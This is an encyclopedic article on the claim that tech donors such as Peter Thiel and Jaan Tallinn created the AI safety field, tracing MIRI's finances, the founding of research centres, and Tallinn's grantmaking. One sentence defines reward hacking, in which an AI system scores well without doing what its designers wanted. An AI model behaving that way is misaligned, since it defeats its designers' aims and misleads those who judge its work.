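# Billionaire Donors and Technology Entrepreneurs Credited as Creators of the AI Safety Field

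## What it means to create a research field

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. It began around 2000 with a few writers and one small nonprofit, and by 2026 it included government institutes, university centres and teams inside the companies that build the most capable systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries to list what the field should study next. Private donors paid for much of the field's growth, and four of the best known made their fortunes in technology: Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz. Many journalists, scholars and political opponents give these men the leading part in the field's history. People inside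 the field often reply that the ideas came first and attracted the money.

### The basic terms

AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers disagree on its exact meaning. Bengio and colleagues define it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that current work leans towards behaviour. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes a looser usage, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Work on that kind of alignment is hard to tell apart from ordinary product improvement, and every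 AI company does it, so it would be odd to credit it to a few philanthropists. The claims about the four donors concern a narrower worry, that a system more capable than its makers might pursue goals they did not intend.

At its most extreme, this is a worry about existential risk. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, used the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition covers extinction and also futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost. Bostrom included badly programmed superintelligence among these risks. In his example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.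 He roughly ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the chance that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off.

Members of the effective altruism movement try to find the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and then fund them or work on them. They look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, which has led some of them to malaria nets and others to AI. Neglect is a large part of the argument for focusing on AI. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, puts the number of alignment researchers at a few thousand, compared with hundreds of thousands or more who work on making AI more powerful. Many members also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral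 priority, so they give great weight to any danger that could affect all later generations.

Claims that billionaires created "the field" refer to AI safety, which has a largely separate history from the neighbouring field of AI ethics. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe AI ethics as a movement concerned above all with bias and discrimination, transparency and power, and AI safety as more technical and more focused on severe or catastrophic outcomes. They warn that the division is crude and that many people and organisations fit it badly.

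### The organisations and the donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study existential threats and other large questions about humanity's prospects. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and it focused mainly on the dangers of AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others started the Future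 of Life Institute, a nonprofit that became known for its open letters and research grants, in 2014.

Three of the organisations are companies. DeepMind, which began in London in 2010 and now belongs to Google, was the first AI company with the stated mission of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit that meant to build AGI and make sure it benefited everyone. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and in 2021 started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All three employ safety researchers but also build the kind of system those researchers worry about, so people can disagree about how much a founder or investor in any of them helped to create AI safety.

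The last organisation, Open Philanthropy, gives money away. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. On 18 November 2025, it announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Of the donors, Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, co-founded the internet telephone service Skype. Musk made an early fortune from PayPal and a far larger one from the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later Asana, which sells software for managing work.

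### Five senses of "create"

Ideas can exist for a long time without a field. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace thoughts about human extinction from natural causes back to artists and scientists of the late nineteenth century, but the academic study of existential risk is much younger. AI safety has a community, which those early writers lacked. *Whose Safety?* (2026), following a description by Ahmed and colleagues, presents it as a body of researchers who share a commitment to working on long-term and catastrophic risk, a set of methods, and overlapping networks of funding. On that description, money helps hold the field together along with beliefs and methods, and a person who supplied any one of these might be called its creator.

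In histories of AI safety the word "created" can stand for at least five contributions:

- originating the ideas, that is, putting forward the questions and arguments that later researchers took up;
- founding an organisation in which people could do the work;
- giving the first money, at a time when few others would;
- giving most of the money, over some stated period;
- making the subject respectable among scientists and officials, or famous among everyone else.

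The work of the British mathematician I. J. Good shows that originating a field's ideas is different from creating the field. In the 1960s he described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers drew heavily on this argument, and Good has as strong a claim as anyone to have originated the ideas. But he set up no institute to study the problem and paid nobody to work on it, and his paper did not make it a recognised subject. Burden and colleagues regard most of the thinking before 2000 as highly speculative.

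Credit for founding an organisation is harder to assign when the organisation later changes its purpose. The Singularity Institute's stated mission in 2000 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Only later did its staff come to see the danger of such a machine as more pressing. Campos and Schiff date this change to 2005, Timelines Wiki dates the change in the official mission to 2007, and Burden and colleagues say the exact date is unclear. Yudkowsky wrote about the risks from early on, but the founders set out to build advanced AI. Someone who credits them with founding the first AI safety organisation is therefore partly crediting them with what it became.

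The two claims about money also need dates. Timelines Wiki lists Thiel and Tallinn as key funders up to 2012, and Open Philanthropy and Musk as key funders in the decade after that. The largest donor did not necessarily make the most difference, because a small gift can matter a great deal to an organisation with no other income, while a very large one may go to groups that would have survived without it.

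Respectability and fame can even work against each other. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked at cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates of both promoted their ideas to the public before doing much scientific or technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring disciplines. Muehlhauser thinks it plausible that the resulting hostility stunted both fields.

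He had a practical reason for asking, since he worked for Open Philanthropy, which had begun to fund research on the risks of advanced AI. He chose his cases partly because they resembled that research as it stood in mid-2016. Funding workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and new centres is called field-building, and he found that the obvious methods often work.

The case he studied most closely was bioethics, where different people filled most of the five roles. From the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised moral questions that American doctors mostly preferred to avoid. Theologians and philosophers worked on them full time and supplied the ideas. Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the first major institute, the Hastings Center, in 1969. Its early money came from John D. Rockefeller III, Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and a federal agency,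 the National Endowment for the Humanities. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute two years later. Courts and government commissions then gave the new experts authority. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did.

Historians of bioethics disagree about how the field arose, and their disagreement resembles the one over AI safety. Fox and Swazey, whom Muehlhauser quotes, think it highly likely that the field would have failed from the start without private foundations and federal agencies. Baker attributes its rise mainly to organised medicine, which stopped making authoritative statements about ethics and left a gap that somebody was bound to fill. Muehlhauser's own impression is that the funders did most of the obvious things and were lucky that so much came of them.

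Donors sometimes contribute ideas as well as money. The Rockefeller Foundation counts molecular biology among the fields it helped start, and one of its officers, Warren Weaver, named the field. Because a funder's staff can shape what a field studies and what people call it, financial and intellectual contributions are harder to separate than the list of five suggests.

### Two accounts of how the field began

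In the donor-centred account, the field exists mainly because of wealthy backers. In the usual version, rich technologists took up an uncommon worry and paid for institutes, grants, fellowships and student groups. People who came through these programs then took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government, where they spread the worry further. Anchorage Daily News (2023) carried such a report about Stanford and other elite universities, in which Open Philanthropy had built "a scaffolding of think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions" and much else to develop a supply of talent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) told a similar story about the previous decade, in which donors used grants to urge elite institutions to take existential risk seriously and so created the talent pipeline.

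David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a stronger, political version of the claim in November 2025, when he argued that somebody had manufactured public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a small circle of effective altruist donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. Sacks's claim is about the source of a public opinion, while the newspaper stories are about where a profession got its people, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

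In the ideas-first account, arguments and researchers came first, and the donors were among the people they persuaded. Burden and colleagues tell the history this way, and almost everyone they discuss at length is a thinker: Good, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, Yudkowsky, and Bostrom. In their history, funding becomes prominent only after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and won praise from Musk and Bill Gates. They say the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and money. They also give some of the credit to the rapid advance of deep learning from 2012, which neither philosophers nor philanthropists brought about. It made powerful AI easier to picture and attracted its own talent and funding.

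*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also traces the field to philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In its account, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their concerns into a technical programme of five problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism came later and heavily influenced the field's direction.

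Supporters of the two accounts can agree on nearly every grant and publication date. They disagree about whether the arguments would have found people to work on them without rich backers, and whether the backers would have given anything without the arguments. Some writers accept parts of both accounts. Campos and Schiff trace the founding to small intellectual communities, especially transhumanists, who welcome the prospect of a "posthuman" future, and the "rationalists" who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings on how to think better. But they also say that the importance of Open Philanthropy's money, once it arrived, is difficult to overstate. *Effective altruism in depth* lists "Helping to create the field of AI alignment research" among the things people in the movement have done. Since the movement includes both donors and thinkers, supporters of either account could accept that description.

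## Peter Thiel and the first backers of the Singularity Institute

Two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, paid for the Singularity Institute in 2000. They and Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive sooner. Peter Thiel, the institute's best-known early donor, first gave money more than five years later.

### The Atkinses

Yudkowsky had worked out a programme before he found a backer. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" from November 1996, when he was 17. A first design for a superhuman AI followed in 1998, and a document called "The Plan to Singularity" in January 2000. He met Brian Atkins on an online transhumanist mailing list, and the two of them incorporated the institute in Georgia with Sabine Atkins that July. By September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the Plan obsolete, partly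 because the institute now existed.

Yudkowsky decided within about eight months that the machine he was trying to hasten could be dangerous, according to *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, an extract from *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Timelines spreads the change over 2000 to 2003, as he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His publications fit the earlier date for his first doubts. In April 2001 he released a draft of "Creating Friendly AI", and in June the institute published guidelines on the subject. By "friendly" he means an AI that can keep rewriting its own program without losing goals that are good for people.

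The institute kept trying to build AI anyway. In July 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman machine, and it canceled the project in 2003.

The Atkinses had backed Yudkowsky himself, and when he reached a new conclusion, the institute slowly followed him into a different project from the one they had paid for. This supports the ideas-first account of the field's content, since no donor asked him to worry about superintelligence. But the money gave Yudkowsky an organisation and, before long, a living, which the essays could not. The institute's filings for 2002 to 2004 record grants to him for AI research.

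It is unclear how much the Atkinses gave. The institute did not accept donations until April 2001, when it received tax-exempt status, so the founders presumably funded it until then. *Singularity Institute* (2011), an old copy of the Wikipedia article, says that transhumanists and futurists contributed in the early years. MIRI's *Top Contributors* does not include the Atkinses, but it lists only donors who have given $5,000 or more and wish to be recognised.

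The sums were small. Brandon Reinhart reviewed the institute's tax filings while deciding whether to donate, and reported in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) that it held about $32,000 at the end of 2004.

### Thiel's first gifts

The institute had begun looking for larger donors by then. In March 2004 it appointed Tyler Emerson, who worked in nonprofit management and fundraising, as executive director, and in February 2005 it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. Later that year, according to Hagey, Yudkowsky met Thiel at a dinner held by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. One reader of *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), the first draft of Reinhart's analysis, suspected that Thiel would never have supported the institute if it had stayed in Atlanta. This is a reasonable guess, and it suggests that the institute's staff deserve some of the credit for Thiel's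 money.

Thiel first supported the Singularity Institute through a matching drive that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. He matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and the drive reached the full amount. His contribution alone was three times what the institute had held at the end of 2004. He joined its board of advisers a few days before the drive closed.

A second, larger drive followed in May 2007. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* reports that Thiel provided half of the $400,000 in matching funds, or $200,000. The filings that Reinhart read show $125,000 from Thiel in 2007. Both figures could be right if some of the money arrived in another year, or if the drive did not use up all the matching funds.

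Thiel, and later his foundation, remained important funders until 2015. MIRI puts the foundation's total at $1,627,000.

### His share of the institute's income

MIRI's donor page doesn't break donations down by year. Reinhart's reading of the filings supplies some of the missing figures, and the institute's staff gave another in February 2011 to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy. According to the notes published by Karnofsky (2011), the staff said the institute had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database entry drawn from tax returns, gives total contributions from 2010 onwards.

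| Period | Thiel's giving | Compared with | Thiel's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 | $200,000 raised by the matching drive | 50% |
| 2007 | $125,000 | $323,000 from the three largest donors | 39% |
| Year to February 2011 | $250,000 | $500,000–700,000 in income, by the staff's estimate | 36–50% |
| 2010 to 2015 | At most about $1.4 million | $6.58 million in contributions | At most 21% |

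The last row is an upper limit on what Thiel gave after 2009. It is his reported total minus the 2006 and 2007 gifts, so any gifts in 2008 or 2009 would lower the figure.

The staff's estimate for the year to February 2011 was also too low, if that year was much like calendar year 2010. The 2010 tax return shows $756,002 in contributions and $914,898 in total revenue. Thiel's $250,000 would then be a third of the contributions and a little over a quarter of the revenue.

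Thiel was thus the largest individual donor on record in the early years, but in 2007 Robert F. Zahra Jr gave $123,000, only $2,000 less than Thiel, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Accounts of how AI safety began rarely mention Zahra, and he does not appear on MIRI's public list. One commenter on Reinhart's draft wondered whether Thiel gave more than all other donors combined. The filings rule that out for 2007 and make it very unlikely for 2010.

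It is harder to say whether the institute could have managed without Thiel. Reinhart stated in his draft that it could not have provided its services without Thiel's initial support. In the finished version, he dropped that sentence and wrote that Thiel and several other big donors supplied most of the revenue. Reinhart admitted that he was an amateur at reading tax forms, and he came away a supporter of the institute. MIRI now lists him as a donor of $50,050.

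The institute's tax return for 2010 shows $644,669 in expenses. Without Thiel's $250,000 gift, revenue would have been about $665,000, so the institute would just have broken even, and his money roughly equalled that year's surplus. The gift was also slightly more than the combined salaries of the four full-time employees, about $226,000. Karnofsky's notes put costs lower, at around $500,000 a year, but the staff's estimate of income without Thiel's gift was only $250,000 to $450,000, too little to cover them. The return deserves more weight because the staff were giving rough figures in conversation. Still, the institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, and its reserves would not have paid for a year's work.

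The staff also did not say they lacked money. When Karnofsky asked whether more funding would let them expand, they said they had no immediate plans to use it that way. They were still doing the groundwork for a project to build a friendly AI, and that project might one day cost several million dollars a year.

Some later donors gave MIRI much more than Thiel did. Open Philanthropy has given $15.9 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given $5.4 million. Tallinn's direct gifts total $1,631,447, almost the same as Thiel's. In 2021 alone, MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions, nearly sixteen times the listed total from Thiel's foundation. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still names the foundation among its largest contributors, but any case for Thiel as a creator of the field has to rest on the timing of his gifts rather than their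 size.

### The Singularity Summit and the writings

The institute founded a conference called the Singularity Summit with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for optimistic forecasts about the singularity. The first summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, and the institute ran one every year until 2012.

The Summit began with the support of rich patrons and at first cost the institute money. The 2007 event cost $101,577, a large sum for an organisation of that size, and attendance was free until 2008. The institute then began to sell tickets and take sponsors, and by 2010 the conference ran at a surplus. Programme revenue, which Reinhart traced entirely to the Summit, rose from $158,891 in 2010 to $282,134 in 2011, almost 30 per cent of the institute's total revenue.

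The Summit also brought in people who later became important to the field. Timelines repeats a claim that it was a key cause of Max Tegmark's interest in AI safety, and therefore of the founding of the Future of Life Institute. If that is right, the Summit may have done more for the field than any research the Singularity Institute was funding at the time. It did less for the Singularity Institute's reputation. Karnofsky observed in 2011 that many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few of them explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

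Thiel's endorsement also carried limited weight. When Karnofsky said that people who ought to know better seemed to ignore the institute's arguments, the staff answered that their two biggest endorsers were probably Thiel and Tallinn. Karnofsky replied that he already knew about Thiel, but he thought a conversation with Tallinn, an investor with a programmer's background who had looked for rebuttals, might change his mind. He wanted to see patents, publications or products, and did not consider a famous backer a substitute for them.

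Much of the rest of the money went to salaries, including Yudkowsky's, which was about $80,000 a year by then. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, a series of essays on how to reason well, first on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, a site Yudkowsky started in February 2009. The essays were part of his paid work. The institute listed them among its accomplishments in its review of 2009 and called LessWrong a key place for finding recruits. Many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there.

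Thiel contributed fairly directly to the growth of the rationalist movement by helping to pay the man who wrote its founding texts. A LessWrong member's introduction to the interview transcript *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) says that Thiel spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013 and for many years funded Leverage Research, another organisation in the same circles. It also lists anti-aging research and seasteading, the building of settlements at sea, among the causes he funded. His giving seems to reflect a desire for more ambitious technology, and concern about AI was not an obvious fit with that.

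### DeepMind

In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect them with their first funder, and Hagey describes him as an inspiration to one of the co-founders. Thiel invested $2.25 million in DeepMind, more than all of his listed gifts to the institute.

This was an investment in a company, and Thiel could hope to make money from it, but it came out of the same relationship. Hagey says that Yudkowsky had a profound effect on Thiel's early investments in AI. A history that describes Thiel only as Yudkowsky's funder leaves out that influence.

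The episode led towards building AGI, so it is awkward evidence for crediting either man with creating AI safety. Hagey also traces OpenAI partly to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress. Musk, who met DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in the same investor circles, came to OpenAI by a different route. The Spectator reports that Altman called Yudkowsky critical in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, thus both owe something to Yudkowsky, who spent most of his career warning about the technology they were trying to build.

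### Thiel's second thoughts

Hagey concludes that Thiel unintentionally seeded the subcultures that now fear AI, and she reports that he feels some guilt about it. Her evidence for the connection is good, since the dates and the money both fit, but "seeded" slightly overstates his role. Yudkowsky had turned to the dangers of AI well before the 2005 dinner, and he began the Sequences on Hanson's blog. Thiel's money helped a small existing group last and attract others.

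Thiel recalls that he was supporting people who were building AGI, and that around 2015 they turned Luddite, his word for enemies of technology. The institute's own statements support the first part of this account. When he made his first gift, its tax forms still gave its purpose as creating a self-improving AI, and in 2007 it changed this to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence".

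He would also have seen plenty of warnings. The institute gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere in 2005, before Thiel's first gift. From 2010 its mission included improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. In 2011 the staff told Karnofsky they were wary of patents and commercial products, because publishing ideas that helped others build AGI could work directly against their aims. In 2013 the institute cut back its public outreach to focus on mathematical research into friendly AI, and Thiel kept giving throughout these changes.

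The date of 2015 is also odd because MIRI's mission that year still allowed it, if necessary, to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs in March 2023. In 2024, nine years after Thiel's funding ended, MIRI adopted a strategy of persuading the major powers to stop developing the most advanced AI. Thiel may have noticed a change of mood among people he knew that official statements would not show, but the opposition to AI that he now attacks became the institute's policy long after he had left.

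By August 2024 his view had hardened, though it was mixed. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* transcribes his interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, in which Thiel said he disliked both effective altruists and Luddites but thought they were winning the argument. He found it plausible that AI companies would promise to be careful and then cut corners. If Silicon Valley's best story ended with people going to the glue factory like horses, he said, he would probably want to become a Luddite too.

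Thiel rejected the proposed remedy, global control of the computing power used for AI, because it sounded worse to him than the danger it was meant to prevent. He expected such control to come anyway, and compared its supporters to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. He said people were watching for Dr Strangelove, the mad scientist from the film, and overlooking the person who would stop everything in the name of safety.

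Thiel put the same idea in religious terms in a series of lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to recordings described in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Gizmodo found this funny because Thiel is at least partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career.

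### Creating a field by accident

Thiel did not intend to create the AI safety field and now opposes it, but he can still be one of its causes. If his money kept the institute going in 2006, it did so regardless of what he thought he was funding. The same reasoning applies to the Atkinses. Neither they nor Thiel set out to fund a movement that fears AI, so it is hard to describe these years as a case of rich people buying a message.

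We usually call someone the creator of a thing because he meant to make it, or at least recognised it as his own afterwards. Thiel did not think of the arguments or found the institute, and other people gave money before he did. But he was the largest known donor at a time when there were few, and he lent the subject a famous name and a stage. These were real contributions that another donor might not have made.

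Thiel's ignorance should not be overstated either, since he knew these people for a decade and they never hid their belief that AI could go badly wrong. He can plausibly say he did not intend the later campaign to stop AI development. Other people funded MIRI in those years, among them Open Philanthropy, Buterin and several anonymous cryptocurrency investors. Thiel has a better claim to have helped create the early research on friendly AI, which he supported at the time, than to have helped create the politics he now compares to the work of the Antichrist.

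## Jaan Tallinn as convert, co-founder and investor

Unlike Thiel, Jaan Tallinn gave money to the Singularity Institute because Yudkowsky's warnings had convinced him. He later co-founded two institutes and funded hundreds of projects. He has also profited from the industry that worries him, through early investments in DeepMind and Anthropic.

### From reader to donor

Tallinn was one of Skype's first engineers and made his fortune from its sale in 2009. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the transcript of a conversation at an effective altruism conference, he recalls coming to AI risk through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He was convinced by the idea of recursive self-improvement, also called the intelligence explosion, which he credits to Good.

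Tallinn began as a sceptic, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He changed his mind in March 2009, after four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. Tallinn says he checks arguments much as he checks programs, by looking for a bug, and gives an argument some probability if he can't find one. He found this habit useful with the people he calls the "weird people at the Singularity Institute".

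Kahn (2020), in the Fortune article *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn's experience as an early investor in DeepMind first set off his concerns. But DeepMind began in 2010, a year after the airport meeting. The mistake matters because it suggests that Tallinn spotted the danger himself as an investor, when an essayist's writing had persuaded him. Kahn also calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI. Semafor, in a more detailed account, reports that he offered to pay for safety research there and met its staff regularly, but never put money in.

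Karnofsky had thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind, but Tallinn's background did not persuade him. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* records that Karnofsky appreciated Tallinn's thoughtfulness but still disagreed with the institute about friendly AI. He thought their differences came from philosophy and intuitions about how people would use AI, and had little to do with programming.

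### Who brought the Cambridge founders together

Huw Price was more impressed. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) describes sharing a taxi with Tallinn in the summer of 2011. Tallinn told him he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price, a philosopher about to take up a new chair at Cambridge, already knew Good's argument, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone with such a practical record in software.

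Price also knew Martin Rees, then master of Trinity College, who had his own long-standing fears about technology, especially biotechnology. Price writes that it occurred to him that he could be a catalyst between Tallinn and Rees and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, and the three of them began to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre's page, *Huw Price*, dates the founding to 2012 and names all three as co-founders.

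Price therefore took the initiative, although he may not have been the first of the three to suggest a centre. Tallinn supplied the worry about AI and made it credible. Tallinn's recollection agrees with this. In 2018 he cited Price's essay as an example of how his own reputation could get people to take seriously an argument they had heard before.

Price and his co-founders chose to have the institute study catastrophic risks from human technology in general, rather than only the AI risk that worried Tallinn. Price thought there was cause for concern about AI, but he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. One Cambridge zoologist told Price that deadly designer bacteria worried him most and that the danger from AI seemed far-fetched by comparison.

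It is less clear whether Tallinn, Tegmark or someone else first proposed the Future of Life Institute two years later. Tallinn spoke at a Singularity Summit around 2010, so if the Summit did prompt Tegmark's interest in AI safety, the two men had a source in common. Musk, not Tallinn, funded the institute's first large round of grants. According to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, TIME magazine highlighted Tallinn's part in "founding and funding" both institutes. This is fair, though he had co-founders and was not the only funder.

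### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

For his first decade as a donor, Tallinn gave seed money to people who seemed capable and shared his aims, and gave more if they stayed and did well. By 2018 he had supported 10 to 20 organisations and projects this way. He had started to scale up his giving in 2017, for a reason he called half-joking. He thinks the human economy will quite likely not survive the arrival of human-level AI, in which case there is no point in holding on to money.

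Most of Tallinn's publicly visible later giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he shares each decision with a panel of grant evaluators called recommenders. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains the method, called the S-Process, which is short for "Simulation Process". Twelve people served as recommenders in 2025. Each recommender enters a marginal utility function for each applicant, a curve showing the value of each additional dollar. The first $100,000 might keep a small group going, while the fifth $100,000 might pay for something it could do without, so the curve would fall. The recommenders adjust their curves as they discuss the applicants.

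Tallinn enters his own curves, which show how much he values deferring to each recommender. The software uses both sets of curves to simulate many ways of delegating his money. It also creates an artificial recommender from the average of everyone's curves. Tallinn can then adjust the amounts himself.

Grants recommended in the 2025 round totaled $34.33 million, far above the fund's estimate of $10–20 million. Six recommenders worked on the main track, three on applications concerned with fairness, and three on applications concerned with freedom. The fund had expected each group of three to recommend $2–4 million, but the fairness group recommended $1.8 million and the freedom group recommended $13.99 million. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, so the gap probably reflects his preferences as well as theirs.

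According to the fund's home page, as copied by Longterm Wiki, its assessors are independent, their membership changes regularly, and they may support work outside Tallinn's own priorities. They come from a fairly small circle. In 2025 they included Nathan Labenz, who had interviewed Tallinn on stage in 2018, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* introduces as executive director of the Cambridge centre. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leaders, sat on the main track. MIRI received a recommendation of $1.607 million, about as much as all of Tallinn's earlier direct gifts to it. Only $46,000 came from the main track, so MIRI's leaders can't have directly steered much of the money there.

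About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors also give. The fund says it wants to diversify funding sources and make its grantees more independent, which is sensible given how many small groups rely on this donor.

The fund has grown quickly. Longterm Wiki lists revenue of $1.9 million for 2019 and $5.7 million for 2020. Granted AI, a grant-listing site, repeats the fund's estimate of $20–40 million for 2026. Estonian World reports a total of about $150 million for more than 300 projects.

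Tallinn also publishes his own totals. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he committed to giving minimum sums for the years 2020 to 2024. He keeps much of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and he tied the pledge to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. For 2024 he owed 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, or $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports grants of $51 million, about 31 times the total MIRI lists from Thiel's foundation.

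### What Tallinn claims for himself

Tallinn calls himself a co-founder of particular organisations, and in these accounts he does not claim to have founded the field. In a comment on his 2024 overview, he explains that he gives so much in America, despite being European, because when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it was already in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. This is evidence for the ideas-first account, because it shows a donor going where the researchers already were.

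Tallinn says his more unusual contribution was his "brand". He lent his reputation to arguments that seemed sound to him but came from people whom nobody important would listen to. In 2018 he said that probably the best development of the previous eight years was that people could talk publicly about AI safety without being ostracised. He thought there was still more to do, because mass unemployment was the strangest effect of AI that anyone could raise in respectable company. He had begun to describe AI as an environmental risk, hoping this would sound more tangible.

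Others give him more credit. Kahn calls him the technology investor who has "arguably done the most" about the danger. A reader of the 2024 overview thanked him for funding perhaps a majority, adjusted for quality, of the worthwhile attempts to avert doom. Another credited him with much of the help that allowed the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to start. Both readers were grateful to him and so not neutral, but the second claim is at least specific, and the project also received the largest listed recommendation of 2025, at $2.035 million.

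Tallinn's own description seems closer to the truth. He arrived about nine years after the Singularity Institute began, so he can't be the source of its ideas or its first money. He can fairly claim to have helped make the subject respectable, and he was an early and sometimes very large funder of many small organisations.

### The investment in Anthropic

Tallinn has also invested more than $100 million in more than 100 technology startups. He was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. He told Semafor that his philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". If someone was going to finance these companies, he wanted it to be someone who would push them towards safety.

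Tallinn had met Dario Amodei through MIRI before Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Amodei and his colleagues left partly because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Semafor says Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard the news, while Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026) says Amodei approached him.

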